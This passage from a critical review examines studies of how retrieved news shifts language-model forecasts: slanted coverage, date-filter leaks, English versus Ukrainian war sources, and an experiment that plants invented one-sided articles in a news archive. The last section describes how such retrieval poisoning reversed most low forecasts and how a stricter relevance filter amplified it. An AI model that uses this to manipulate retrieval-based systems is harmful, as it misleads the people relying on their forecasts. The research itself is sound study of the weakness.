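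| Entertainment | 68 → 56 | 68 → 40 | 64 → 44 | 52 → 56 | −14 |

The gains and losses nearly cancel. Together, the models gave 382 correct answers out of 600 without news and 373 with it. Only GPT-5 improved overall, from 94 to 99 out of 150, and its accuracy did not fall in any category.

Each category has 25 questions, so each question is worth four percentage points. GPT-4.1's rise on finance from 40% to 68% is a net gain of seven questions, and DeepSeek-R1's fall on entertainment from 68% to 40% is a net loss of seven. If only seven answers changed and each was equally likely to go either way, all seven would go the same way 1.6% of the time. If eleven changed, a net change of at least seven in either direction would happen 6.5% of the time. The table contains 24 such comparisons, so one or two of the largest shifts could be luck. The models also read the same snippets about the same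 questions, so a few bad searches could explain their shared losses in entertainment and technology.

Accuracy is a crude measure because it ignores any change in a forecast that doesn't cross 50%, but the study's Brier scores appear to contain an error. GPT-4.1 got 22 of the 25 geopolitics questions right without news, but its Brier score on them is 0.40. The worst possible score with 22 correct answers is 0.34, from giving 50% on all 22 and 100% to the wrong answer on the other three. The models stated how confident they were in their answer, and the calculation probably treated this as the probability of "yes". A correct "no" with 90% confidence would then score 0.81 instead of 0.01.

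Karkar and Chopra describe three ways in which news misled models, with one example of each. The clearest candidate for slant is a question from April 11, 2025 about whether tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. They did not. The researchers report that a model correctly answered "no" with 85% confidence, then read headlines suggesting that a rise to 150% was "likely" and switched to "yes" with 65% confidence, which raised its probability of a rise above 150% from 15% to 65%. The headlines were about a possible increase, but the question required a tariff that was in force.

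In the full reasoning in the paper's appendix, the probability rises only from 12% to 42%, so the answer stays "no" and counts as correct both times, although the question's Brier score worsens from 0.014 to 0.176. The account of the reversal also mentions headlines from late April and May, which the study's date limit should have excluded.

Some of the rise was justified. Without news, the model didn't know that the United States had just raised its tariffs on Chinese goods to as much as 145%, by some reports, so a further rise to 150% would be small. To isolate propagation, the researchers would need a third forecast from a model that had read only the current rate. If that forecast were 35%, the facts would account for 23 of the 30 points, and the speculation in the coverage would account for the other seven.

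Their example of recency bias, or giving too much weight to the latest news, has the same problem. The question was whether the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 two days later. The model's probability rose from 34% to 54% after it read that the index was "flirting with 6,000", and the index did not end up above 6,050. But most of the rise came from relevant information about the index's current level. In its first answer, the model had described that level as unknown and given a 50 to 65% chance if the index already stood at 6,000 or more.

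In the last example, the error came from search results about the wrong subject, not from slant. A model initially gave a 58% chance that applications to MATS, an academic program, would open in March. It lowered its forecast to 35% after seeing snippets that were mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials. Applications did open in March.

The paper doesn't count how often each kind of failure occurred. DeepSeek-R1 gave its final answers without its reasoning, so the cause of its losses on entertainment is unknown.

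### Why a longer run of news did not help

A forecaster usually follows a question for weeks and adjusts the estimate as news arrives. Yuan and colleagues tested this with their pairs of questions and news items. They looked for new comments from forecasters on Metaculus to find moments when something had happened. They then searched Google for articles from the previous week and kept the one whose text was most similar to the comment.

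Each model answered once as of the day the question opened, without news, and once as of the article's date, with the article's headline text. The researchers compared the direction (up, down or still) and size of the change with the change in the human crowd's forecast over the same period. The models updated too little, so all of them were further from the crowd after reading the news than before.

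In a second version, the models received every news item since the question opened, in date order. The added news did not improve the results, even though the crowd's change reflects all the news from that period, not only the latest item. The best model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, matched the crowd's direction in 32% of cases, down from 35%. An 8-billion-parameter Llama trained in the same way fell from 34% to 30%. The smallest model stayed at about 25%.

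The team also asked the models whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all. The Llama model was right 49% of the time with only the latest item and 44% with the full series. With the full series, the Qwen model wrongly answered "up" in 278 cases where the crowd forecast had not moved, compared with 221 with only the latest item.

Yuan and colleagues suggest that people discount old news, whereas the models give every item similar weight and treat minor developments as evidence of change. They did not test this by removing old items or marking them as old. The press's choice of what to cover could also contribute. Journalists seldom write about quiet days, so a longer series of articles contains more apparent reasons to expect the event. This would fit the increase in wrong "up" answers.

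The test also put the models at a disadvantage because they gave their probabilities as whole numbers from 1 to 10, while any change in the crowd's forecast counted as a move. If the crowd went from 60% to 63%, a model could match it only by moving a full step. This may be one reason the models did better when they only had to name the direction. The second prompt had a later date as well as news, and a forecast can reasonably change just because a deadline is closer.

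### Later information in old pages

Yuan and colleagues avoided scoring updates by the outcome, but most tests of retrieval use outcomes. Most also use questions that have already been resolved, so that researchers don't have to wait for the answers. Such a test is fair only if the model cannot read anything written after the forecast date. Researchers usually rely on a search engine's date filter to ensure this.

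El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested how well these filters work. They ran searches for 393 resolved Metaculus questions, set Google's filter to the day each question opened, and had the model gpt-oss-120b examine the 38,879 pages returned. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after that day, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. The figures for DuckDuckGo were 81% and 55%. On a sample of 134 pages, the model gave the same severity score as human annotators 76% of the time, and most disagreements were between neighboring scores.

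Some pages had changed since publication. For a question from November 2021 about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, Google returned a 2017 missile database whose owners had kept adding launches through 2023. It also returned a 2016 article displayed beside a list of related stories, one of which reported a launch in December 2023. Dates on pages can also be wrong. A page marked as last updated in 2020 mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. Omissions can also reveal the answer, as in a CNN timeline of US-Iran relations that ran to 2025 and included no war.

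The researchers then had gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 questions from 2025, each of which had at least one page that revealed the answer. They varied which pages it received.

| Pages in the prompt | Average number of pages | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.244 |
| No later information | 73.5 | 0.242 |
| Weak, major or complete leaks | 9.6 | 0.128 |
| Major or complete leaks | 4.8 | 0.108 |
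| Complete leaks only | 2.6 | 0.129 |

The pages without leaks made almost no difference to the error, though a researcher who compared the first row with the fourth would conclude that retrieval cuts it by more than half. Retrieval without leaks could still help, since the test used whatever pages the search returned rather than the most relevant news, and leaving out leaky pages also removes any legitimate facts in them.

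These 93 questions exaggerate the average effect of leaks, because the researchers chose them for having a page that revealed the answer. As a rough estimate, if leaks improved the score by 0.136 on 41% of questions and did nothing for the rest, the average improvement would be 0.056. Halawi and colleagues, using a different model and different search services, measured a total benefit from retrieval of 0.020, so the effect of leaks could easily be larger than the effect a study is trying to measure.

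Leaks also hide the harm from slant. In the earlier example of the besieged town, a slanted outlet raised the forecast to 43% when the evidence justified 27%. If the search also returns a page from the following month that says the town held, the model will put the chance near zero whatever the outlet's slant. If searches returned such a page for 41% of questions, the measured propagation would fall from 16 points to about nine. Leaks can also offset news that pushes forecasts up, because most forecasting questions resolve "no" (67% of the yes-or-no questions in the spring 2026 Metaculus tournament did), so leaked answers lower the average forecast. Leaks distort comparisons between outlets too, since an outlet that updates its old pages or lists recent stories beside them will appear to give better evidence. A developer who uses forecasts affected by leaks to correct a system's probabilities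 will correct for the wrong errors.

El Lahib and colleagues recommend using copies of the web saved before each outcome. Live tournaments avoid the problem because nobody knows the answers yet. PROPHET removes articles that a model rates as directly answering the question, but pages with strong hints may still get through. Karkar and Chopra removed snippets with late dates, but could not have caught pages that were misdated or later updated. Any remaining leaks would have made the news look more useful than it was, so they could explain part of the gains on finance and sports but are unlikely to explain the losses on technology and entertainment.

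## English and Ukrainian sources in forecasts of the war in Ukraine

Khandoga and colleagues gave language models the same questions about the war in Ukraine with different sets of sources, and measured how far each set moved the forecasts toward Russian success. They conclude that English-language news makes models overestimate Russian advances, and that Ukrainian military sources reduce the error. Their data support the first conclusion for two of three models, although material other than news may have caused part of the shift. The data only weakly support the second conclusion.

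### Questions and sources

The study uses 111 questions from Polymarket. Of these, 65 are about territory, such as whether Russia will capture a particular town by a given date, and 46 are about diplomacy, such as negotiations, sanctions and aid. On several dates while each question was open, the models forecast its market price up to seven days ahead. They made about 93,000 forecasts in all.

Three of the models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini, finished training before the outcomes occurred. A fourth, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, trained on later text that included some information about the outcomes. The researchers use this "contaminated" model as a control. They argue that any errors it shares with the others don't come from a lack of information about what happened.

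In the first of five conditions, a model receives only an overview of the market and the current price. This is close to a no-retrieval baseline, except that the price already reflects traders' reading of the news. The second condition supplies a chart of past prices, and the third supplies English news. The fourth, the full English condition, combines the news and the chart with a map and traders' comments, and the fifth adds Ukrainian military sources.

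The English news consisted of 16,457 articles from 2,217 websites, drawn from GDELT, a database of online news from around the world. American sites supplied 63% of the articles, and specialist military and open-source intelligence sites supplied 1%. The set included no Ukrainian-language analysts. The Ukrainian material included 47,009 posts from 16 channels on the messaging service Telegram, 2,352 articles from the defense news site Militarnyi, and daily loss reports from Ukraine's General Staff. Five of the Telegram channels belong to active or reserve soldiers, including brigade commanders.

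### What the source model predicts

In the researchers' weighted-average model of how sources combine, a forecast that draws on both English and Ukrainian sources has the score

g = (w₀μ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)/(w₀ + w₁ + w₂),

where μ is the prior, x₁ and x₂ are the English and Ukrainian signals, with constant shifts β₁ and β₂, and the w's are the weights. The forecast probability is 1/(1 + e^(−g)).

Suppose the prior score for a besieged town is −3, or a 4.7% chance of capture. English sources alone imply a score of −1.2 (23%), and Ukrainian sources alone imply −3.2 (3.9%). The prior has twice the weight of each set of sources. Combining the prior with only the English sources gives (−6 − 1.2)/3 = −2.4, or 8.3%. Adding the Ukrainian sources gives (−6 − 1.2 − 3.2)/4 = −2.6, or 6.9%.

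From this, the paper derives a general prediction that if English sources favor the attacker more than Ukrainian sources do (β₁ > β₂), adding the Ukrainian ones should lower the expected score on every question. This follows only if the Ukrainian signal is also below the English-only score, which is an average that includes the prior. With a prior of −5 (0.7%) and the rest of the example unchanged, the English-only score is −3.73 (2.3%), and adding the Ukrainian sources raises it to −3.6 (2.7%). The score rises because the Ukrainian signal, though less favorable to Russia than the English one, is still above the English-only score, which the low prior pulls down.

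The formula also doesn't determine whether a lower forecast is more accurate. If Ukrainian sources understate Russian progress, β₂ is negative, and adding them could make the forecast too low.

### How far the forecasts leaned

The table gives the average lean toward Russian capture on the territorial questions, in percentage points above the market price seven days later.

| Model | Price only | Full English | Plus Ukrainian |
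|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +1.8 | +2.3 | +2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.0 | +3.4 | +3.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | +3.2 | +4.6 | +4.3 |
| Average | +2.0 | +3.4 | +3.2 |

English material raised the average lean by 1.4 percentage points, which would turn a forecast of 10% into 11.4%. The shifts in Pro and GPT-5-mini remained significant after a correction for running eight tests. The shift in Flash was not significant even before the correction (p = 0.066).

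Pro's forecasts moved about five times as far as Flash's. Because the two models share training data, Khandoga and colleagues attribute the difference to Pro's deeper reasoning. They suggest that choosing a more conservative model can matter more than improving the sources. A single pair of models is weak evidence for these claims, as they partly acknowledge, and the two may differ in other ways, such as size.

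The lean was much smaller over shorter periods.

| Forecast period | Price only | Full English | Plus Ukrainian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 1 day | −0.2 | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| 3 days | +0.2 | +1.0 | +0.9 |
| 7 days | +2.0 | +3.4 | +3.2 |

The +2.0 in the price-only condition has a simpler explanation than a slant acquired in training, which is how the researchers interpret it. Only three of the 65 territorial questions resolved yes, so the other 62 prices eventually fell to zero. A model that repeated the current price would usually be too high, and by more after a week than after six hours. The contaminated model, whose training data could have revealed the fall, had a lean of only 0.35 points without news. Finding a slant from training would require comparing the models with a forecast of no change in price, which involves no judgment about Russia.

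This problem does not affect the 1.4-point difference. Both forecasts are compared with the same later price, so the price cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

### News alone and the full English condition

The full English condition adds the map, the chart and the traders' comments as well as news, so any of these may account for part of the 1.4 points. The news-only condition helps separate their influence from that of the news. The next table shows each model's average error on the territorial questions, as a percentage above or below the error from forecasting no change in price. Negative numbers are better.

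| Condition | Flash | Pro | GPT-5-mini | Contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price only | −5.3 | +3.5 | +12.9 | −10.4 |
| Chart | −4.9 | +2.3 | +5.6 | −8.2 |
| News | −1.6 | +5.9 | +16.9 | −9.6 |
| Full English | +1.0 | +15.5 | +19.4 | −9.4 |
| Plus Ukrainian | −1.8 | +12.3 | +15.5 | not run |

Every model was less accurate with the news alone than with the price alone. News accounts for about 60% of the accuracy that Flash and GPT-5-mini lost in the full English condition. For Pro, whose forecasts moved furthest, it accounts for only 2.4 of 12 points, or a fifth. The chart alone cannot explain the rest, since Pro did slightly better with it than without it. That leaves the map, the comments, or some interaction between them and the news. Traders' comments may well be slanted toward capture, but that would not be a finding about English-language journalism.

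These error figures measure how much worse the forecasts became, not which way they moved. The increases in error from the full English condition also did not remain statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

News can still help a model that already has the market price. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) studied markets on whether companies would mention particular words and found that richer context consistently improved forecasts. Telling the model to start from the market price and update it improved calibration, and a blend of the price and the model's forecast beat the price alone.

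### Market prices and outcomes as references

In the study, market prices for territorial questions were on average 3.5 points too high compared with what happened. The models' +3.4 is measured against market prices.

With English news, the models' forecasts are 3.4 points above market prices that are themselves 3.5 points too high, so the forecasts are nearly seven points too high. This sum is rough, because prices a week later may be less inflated than earlier ones. The paper at one point compares the two figures instead of adding them, and says that English news brings the models close to the market's own overestimate. Elsewhere the researchers do take the market's error into account, and describe their estimates of the models' bias as conservative. The market's error supports their case here, because a forecast that rises further above an inflated price moves away from the outcomes.

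The 3.5 points are less certain than the researchers' test suggests. The test treats 382 price readings as independent and gives t = 5.58, but all readings for one town share one outcome. If each of the 65 questions counted once, with the same average and spread, t would be about 2.3. One more captured town would have raised the average outcome across questions by 1.5 points. The researchers note that the test uses individual readings and that outcomes alone provide too little data to compare models.

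It is also unclear whether the market was too high because traders read slanted news, since political markets often overprice unlikely events. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) examined 353 million trades on Polymarket and its competitor Kalshi and found that political prices sit too close to 50%. Le corrects for this by raising the odds to a power, which averages 1.45 for politics on Polymarket. A price of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, and 9 to the power of 1.45 is about 24, so the corrected probability is about 4%. That six-point correction, which uses no information specific to Russia, is larger than the whole lean in the Ukraine questions.

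Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, found a weaker pattern. Polymarket purchases below 10 cents lost 19 cents per dollar when all the money spent was pooled, although the confidence interval included zero. They lost 6 cents per dollar when each contract counted equally, but gained 4 cents when related contracts were grouped into events and each event counted equally. Political contracts did show the loss under the first two methods. Comparing the territorial contracts with equally cheap contracts on other subjects would show whether the territorial ones were more overpriced, which war news might explain.

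A contract's price also depends on its deadline. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) studied sets of Polymarket contracts on the same event with different deadlines. A week before the United States struck Iran on February 28, 2026, the contract for a strike by that date stood at 20% and the one for December 31 at 75%. Traders expected a strike, but not so soon. Across 282 such sets, only about an eighth of the information in prices was about when an event would happen rather than whether it would.

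A question about whether a town will fall by the end of the month has the same two parts. A model that reads about an advance may correctly predict that the town will fall but wrongly predict that it will fall this month. On a single contract, that mistake looks the same as a belief in Russian success. Comparing forecasts for several deadlines for the same town would show whether English news raises all of them or only brings the expected date forward.

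Even the outcomes depend on someone's judgment, because Polymarket settles territorial questions using maps from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American think tank, and the Ukrainian mapping project DeepState. In November 2025, someone edited ISW's map to show a false Russian advance at the town of Myrnohrad, and a bet on the town's capture resolved before the advance disappeared from the map, according to 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting*. ISW (2025) apologized for what it called an unauthorized edit and said the edit did not affect its mapping on that or any later day. Responsible Statecraft reported that ISW also objects to the use of its maps for betting. Three of the 65 questions resolved yes, so one wrongly settled bet would be a large share of the evidence on captures.

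### Why most upward moves were wrong

When English material pushed a forecast toward capture, the market showed the push to be wrong in 64 to 72% of cases. This error rate is the most prominent figure in the paper by Khandoga and colleagues, who find it much too far above the 50% expected from a coin toss to be due to chance.

But 50% is probably the wrong baseline. A contract on whether a town will be captured might have a fair price of 10%. Over the next week, either the town is captured and the price rises to 100%, or it holds and the price drops to 8%. For 10% to be fair, the chance of capture that week must be (10 − 8)/(100 − 8), or about 2%. The price therefore drops in about 98% of such weeks, even though nobody has made a mistake. Real prices also move up and down for smaller reasons, so the true share of weeks with a drop will be lower, but it can easily be well above half.

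The sample makes this worse, because 95% of the territorial questions resolved no. Fan and colleagues report that 74% of yes-or-no markets on Polymarket as a whole resolved no. If prices fell in 70% of the weeks studied, a program that raised its forecasts at random would be wrong about 70% of the time. The fair comparison for the error rate of upward moves is the share of weeks in which prices fell, or the error rate of upward moves unrelated to news.

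The same objection applies to the contaminated model. Its upward moves were wrong 72% of the time, compared with 72% for Flash, 71% for GPT-5-mini and 64% for Pro. The researchers infer that the error comes from the text, because knowing the outcomes did not prevent it. But a shared base rate would also produce similar figures in all four models. The error rate also doesn't measure the size or frequency of the moves. With the English material, the contaminated model's overall advantage over the no-change forecast shrank only from 10.4% to 9.4%.

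The paper's suggestion to trust a model only when it predicts a fall in price has the same weakness. Doing so made Flash 3.4% and Pro 3.3% more accurate than the no-change forecast. The researchers take this as a sign that downward forecasts contain real information, while upward ones reflect the slant of the news. But nearly every price in the sample ended at zero, so a rule that ignores upward forecasts would do well anyway, though it would have missed the three captures.

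The researchers checked whether the wording of the questions was responsible. All the territorial questions asked about capture, and a model might tend to raise the probability of whatever event it is asked about. So they also asked whether Russia would *fail* to capture each town, and reversed the prices to match. The two answers sometimes contradicted each other, mostly in one direction, by 47 to 1 in the contaminated model. That model apparently lowered the probability of whichever outcome it was asked about. The paper concludes that English military reporting is stronger evidence against Russian failure than for Russian capture.

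This is evidence against a tendency to say yes, but it fits equally well with the opposite tendency, in which the model assigns a lower probability to any event that the question names. In that case, we can learn something from the contradictions about how the model handles questions, but little about the news.

### Diplomatic questions as a comparison

If English coverage of the war slants toward the attacker, it should distort forecasts about towns more than forecasts about talks. The study found this pattern. On the 46 diplomatic questions, English material did not reduce accuracy, and Flash's accuracy improved slightly (p = 0.03). The study uses these questions as a placebo. They differ from placebo articles, which are neutral texts added to the same question.

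The comparison makes it less likely that the models simply handle long inputs badly. It does not isolate the effect of slant, because diplomatic news is also more useful for forecasting than military news. Governments announce most meetings in advance but seldom announce assaults. Fan and colleagues found that, one day before the first report of an event, the median Polymarket price was 97% for talks, meetings and calls and 32% for military strikes. Even neutral reporting might therefore help models forecast diplomacy but mislead them about strikes.

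Diplomatic news can mislead models as well. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) followed 21 models as they traded on real markets, including one on whether Russia and Ukraine would agree a ceasefire in 2025. On October 13, most of the models switched from "no" to "yes" after two hopeful news items. One quoted President Zelensky saying that the Gaza deal brought hope for Ukraine, and the other reported that Donald Trump had shared intelligence to help Ukraine strike Russian energy targets. The models did not profit from the switch. This is a single episode, but slant by selection usually works this way, through true items that attract attention and have little bearing on the question.

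### The wording of the models' reasoning

Khandoga and colleagues also searched the models' written reasoning for signs of slant. They took one explanation per question from each of the four models, 444 in all, and counted which words appeared near each country's name.

| Expression | Russia | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| "capture" | 143 | 16 |
| "advance into" | 77 | 0 |
| "encircle" | 15 | 2 |
| "hold" | 2 | 3 |
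| "if [country] succeeds" | 60 | 0 |
| "if [country] fails" | 2 | 5 |

Sentences like "despite Ukrainian resistance, Russia continues to advance" appeared 30 times, while sentences in which Ukraine holds despite Russian pressure appeared six times. All four models used 2.3 to 3.7 times as many offensive verbs for Russia as for Ukraine.

Much of this wording would appear in any honest discussion of the questions, because they are about whether Russia will capture a town, and none are about whether Ukraine will advance into one. The count would be more informative alongside the same count from the price-only condition. If "advance into" appeared 70 times there too, the articles would have contributed almost nothing.

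The wording also does not match the forecasts. The contaminated model used the most one-sided language about success and failure, and wrote 37 of the 60 sentences about what happens if Russia succeeds, but its forecasts without news showed almost no lean. The researchers say that framing and prediction diverge in this model. They present the counts as an illustration of the mechanism and say the numerical results do not depend on them. But if wording and forecasts can diverge in one model, the wording of the other three is poor evidence about the cause of their lean.

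Just over half of the models' forecasts (51.5%) cited ISW, and these predicted the direction of the price correctly 50.9% of the time, compared with 61.8% for the rest. The researchers suspect that ISW's detailed and authoritative accounts of offensives make capture seem more likely. Forecasts that cited Russian officials were correct more often than those that did not (61.9% versus 51.9%), perhaps because the models discounted official Russian claims.

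The team warns that citing ISW may only be a sign of a hard question. In the same table, forecasts that cited Ukraine's General Staff were right only 41.5% of the time, tied with open-source intelligence for the lowest accuracy of any source. A slant toward Russian success is unlikely to explain that result, which is a good reason to take the warning seriously.

### What the Ukrainian sources added

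Adding the Ukrainian material lowered the average lean from +3.4 to +3.2 points. The lean fell by 0.3 points in Flash (57% of the shift caused by the English material), 0.1 in Pro (4%) and 0.3 in GPT-5-mini (18%). By the paper's breakdown, 43% of Flash's shift remained. The paper describes that shift as eliminated because what remained was not statistically significant, but the shift had not been significant before the Ukrainian material was added either.

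In a question-by-question comparison of the two conditions, the improvement was not significant for any model (p = 0.10 to 0.37). The Ukrainian sources reduced Flash's error on 37 of the 65 territorial questions and Pro's on 32, about as many as expected by chance. With so few questions, the study could easily miss a real effect of this size, so the result is not evidence that the sources are useless.

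Average error fell in all three models, by more than the small change in lean would suggest. If squared lean is 5% of squared error, within the 2 to 9% range mentioned earlier, a lean of 3.4 points corresponds to a typical error of about 15 points, so removing the lean entirely would barely change accuracy. Most of the improvement came from less scattered forecasts. But all three models were more accurate with the price alone than with the English and Ukrainian material together. On diplomatic questions, the Ukrainian sources raised the error of Flash and Pro by nearly 6% and did not change GPT-5-mini's. The researchers attribute this to the lack of diplomatic news in military channels.

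The team softened its description of these results in a later version. In the abstract in the *Proceedings of the Fifth Ukrainian Natural Language Processing Conference (UNLP 2026)*, the team called market prices a "ground truth proxy" and said that Ukrainian sources partially correct the distortion. In the later version, the team calls the prices an external reference and says that the sources reduce the bias, with partial gains in accuracy that depend on the model. The team also defines "correction" as a smaller deviation from the market price and says that adding sources is not the same as checking facts.

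All 16 Telegram channels present a Ukrainian perspective. Khandoga and colleagues chose them to test whether adding the Ukrainian military's information environment helps, and they don't claim to have tested balanced sourcing. In this sample, however, any source skeptical of Russian advances would have reduced the lean, because almost none of the advances happened by their deadlines. A channel that always predicted the town would hold would have done very well. In a month when several towns fell, the same channels might have made the forecasts worse.

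The Ukrainian sources also contain facts that the English articles lack, such as daily loss figures and reports from brigade commanders, so a lower forecast after reading them may be a justified response to new evidence. In one of the paper's examples, the three clean models gave a 91 to 95% probability that Zelensky would wear a suit before June, reasoning that a papal funeral calls for formal dress. They overlooked that he had avoided suits since the invasion as a political statement. The contaminated model gave 33%. The researchers blame the English-language sources for the gap, but if the articles didn't mention that he avoided suits, more neutral wording would not have closed it.

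Two further conditions would help separate these explanations, one adding the same amount of neutral text and the other adding Russian military channels. If neutral text reduced the lean as much as the Ukrainian posts did, the posts would merely have diluted the English articles. If the Russian channels also reduced it, the benefit would come from detailed frontline reporting from either side.

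## One-sided invented articles added to a news archive

Lu and Zhang tested an extreme kind of slant. They added invented articles, all supporting the same answer, to an archive of real news and measured how much the forecasts of small models changed. Unlike the Ukraine study, their experiment included a comparison with neutral text.

Because the articles were false as well as one-sided, the shifts in forecasts don't measure the effect of slant alone. A model would be right to raise its forecast of insolvency after reading about a bankruptcy filing if the report were true. The experiment shows how closely a forecast follows whatever the search returns. Slanted but accurate news would probably have a smaller effect, since it is limited to events that happened.

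### Questions, archive and controls

Lu and Zhang used 500 resolved questions from ForecastBench. About two-thirds came originally from Polymarket, and only 15% of the 500 resolved "yes". The archive held 17.4 million English articles from 10,600 publishers, collected by the web archive Common Crawl. The researchers allowed only articles that Common Crawl had saved in the 60 days before the forecast. Using the save date instead of the date printed on the article also kept out later edits to old pages.

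Three forecasting systems followed the same steps as the one by Halawi and colleagues, but took the median of five forecasts as the final answer. Two used Qwen 2.5 7B, one in a standard version and the other in a cautious version. The standard version kept up to ten articles rated 4 or higher out of 6. The cautious version kept up to five rated 5 or higher, and its prompt explained that most such questions resolve "no" and that coverage of a possibility is not evidence that it will happen. The third system, Hermes, used a version of Llama 3.1 8B with the standard settings.

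To measure noise, the researchers ran the systems twice without changing the news. The standard system's forecasts differed by 0.06 on average between runs, and 12% of them moved from one side of 50% to the other. In the placebo runs, the researchers added five invented articles meant to treat both sides equally to each question. These articles raised the average forecast by 0.036 in standard Qwen, 0.070 in cautious Qwen and 0.029 in Hermes.

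Some placebo articles may not have been neutral. The published example, written for a question about whether the cryptocurrency issuer Tether would become insolvent, opens with invented subpoenas and a shortfall of nearly $1 billion in the reserves behind its dollar-tied coin, both reasons to expect insolvency. If many placebo articles leaned toward "yes", subtracting their effect makes the effect of the one-sided "yes" articles look smaller than it was.

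### More articles, larger shifts

A single article supporting "yes" raised standard Qwen's forecasts by 0.13 on average, about half the 0.27 increase from ten articles. One article reversed 56% of the forecasts that had been below 50%, three reversed 70%, five reversed 74% and ten reversed 89%.

Some of the 56% would have reversed without one-sided content. Five placebo articles reversed 30% of the forecasts below 50%, and noise alone reversed about 12%. Lu and Zhang did not test a single placebo article, but these figures suggest that the one-sided content of one article accounts for between 26 and 44 percentage points.

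The next table shows the results with five articles. The shifts are toward the answer that the articles supported.

| System | Articles supported | Shift | Shift beyond placebo | Eligible forecasts reversed | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Qwen | yes | 0.215 | 0.179 | 74% | 0.250 → 0.451 |
| Standard Qwen | no | 0.097 | 0.133 | 62% | 0.250 → 0.217 |
| Cautious Qwen | yes | 0.290 | 0.221 | 77% | 0.184 → 0.432 |
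| Cautious Qwen | no | 0.077 | 0.147 | 65% | 0.184 → 0.177 |
| Hermes | yes | 0.157 | 0.127 | 76% | 0.226 → 0.367 |

Articles supporting "no" made both Qwen systems more accurate, even though all the articles were invented. The original forecasts were much too high and 85% of the questions resolved "no", so almost anything that lowered the forecasts helped. A developer who chose sources by their effect on the Brier score would have kept these articles.

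Part of the increase from one article to five comes from the search, which returned only 84% of the invented articles, so a single article could not affect some of the questions. If that were the only reason, adding more articles could have raised the shift only to about 0.13/0.84 = 0.155, not 0.215. The rest could have come from invented articles crowding out real ones, or from the model treating several agreeing reports as confirmation, as models did when Metales and colleagues repeated false claims. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

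The shift also depended on where the invented articles appeared in the search results. With five invented articles in the archive, the shift was 0.26 when one ranked first, 0.08 when the highest-ranked one was seventh or lower, and about zero when the search found none. It reached 0.39 when invented articles made up at least three-quarters of those the system kept. However, Lu and Zhang did not set the rank or the share themselves. If a question has had little real coverage, an invented article will rank high and make up a large share of the input, and few real facts will contradict it. Zhao and colleagues' experiments, which assigned texts to positions at random, are better evidence that order itself matters.

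Publisher labels made no difference to the shift, possibly because the model never received them. The published prompts have no separate field for the publisher.

Five articles reversed 58% of eligible forecasts on questions from Metaculus, compared with 74% on questions from Polymarket. Lu and Zhang note that Metaculus questions concern events further in the future and have more detailed rules for deciding the outcome. Only 57 of the questions came from Metaculus, though, so chance may explain some of the difference.

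### Why the stricter filter backfired

Lu and Zhang tested several defenses separately, but the relevance filter already built into each system also affected the results. It rated the invented articles 5.8 out of 6 on average, compared with 3.4 for real ones, because they addressed the question more directly. Raising the minimum rating from 4 to 5 therefore removed mostly real news. The standard system kept up to ten articles, of which 4.1 on average were invented, while the cautious system kept up to five, of which 3.7 were invented. The average shift beyond the placebo rose from 0.18 to 0.22 when the articles supported "yes".

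A strict filter could favor slanted real news in the same way. An article speculating that a town is about to fall answers the forecasting question more directly than a report on the defenders' supplies, so it would probably get a higher rating.

The two systems differed in their prompts as well as in the filter. The cautious prompt told the model to move far from the base rate only if reports described concrete, confirmed developments, and the invented articles appeared to describe such developments. The cautious system also had more room to rise because its forecasts started lower. They averaged 39% before the invented articles were added and 68% after, while the standard system's average rose from 49% to about 70%. Although its forecasts moved further, the cautious system ended with a slightly better Brier score.

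### Ordinary news also raised the forecasts

The runs without invented articles are the most relevant to everyday forecasting. The table's last column, calculated from the published averages, gives the share of the Brier score that comes from squared directional bias.

| System | News | Average forecast | Brier score | Share due to lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Qwen | none | 33% | 0.159 | 20% |
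| Standard Qwen | retrieved | 49% | 0.250 | 46% |
| Cautious Qwen | retrieved | 39% | 0.184 | 31% |
| Hermes | none | 42% | 0.192 | 38% |
| Hermes | retrieved | 48% | 0.226 | 48% |
| Always 15% | none | 15% | 0.127 | 0% |

Retrieval made standard Qwen and Hermes less accurate, almost entirely because it raised their forecasts. The increase in squared bias accounts for about nine-tenths of the increase in the Brier score in standard Qwen and all of it in Hermes. The news did help both models distinguish questions that resolved "yes" from those that resolved "no". The chance that a randomly chosen "yes" question had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen "no" question rose from 71% to 72% in standard Qwen and from 72% to 75% in Hermes. Bias is also a much larger part of the error here than in the Ukraine study.

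The system's average forecast was 20% with no articles and 46% with three to five. Likely events may attract more coverage, which would explain some of this gap. The placebo runs are stronger evidence that extra text raises forecasts, because the researchers controlled how many articles they added. The placebo raised forecasts by 3 to 7 percentage points, more than the 1.4 points that English material added in the Ukraine study. The Ukraine study used stronger models, which may be less sensitive to extra text, but only a placebo could show how much of the 1.4 points came from slant.

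The cautious prompt included an explicit warning that coverage of a possibility is not evidence for it, but the system's forecasts still averaged 24 points above the share of questions that resolved "yes".

Genuine articles could also mislead the models badly when they pointed to the wrong outcome. Lu and Zhang mention reports of an apology letter from Zelensky to Trump and of a media deal between the broadcaster ESPN and the National Football League, but they don't count how often this happened. They suggest the model treats any article on the topic as strong evidence, which would also fit the rumors that misled models in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*.

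These models were poor forecasters to begin with. With retrieval, all three did worse than a constant forecast of 15%, though nobody could have known in advance that 15% was the right constant. Standard Qwen did no better than a constant 50%. Market prices scored 0.074. The forecasts of models this inaccurate may be unusually easy to shift, so the sizes of these shifts may not apply to the best current systems.

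### Tests on stronger models

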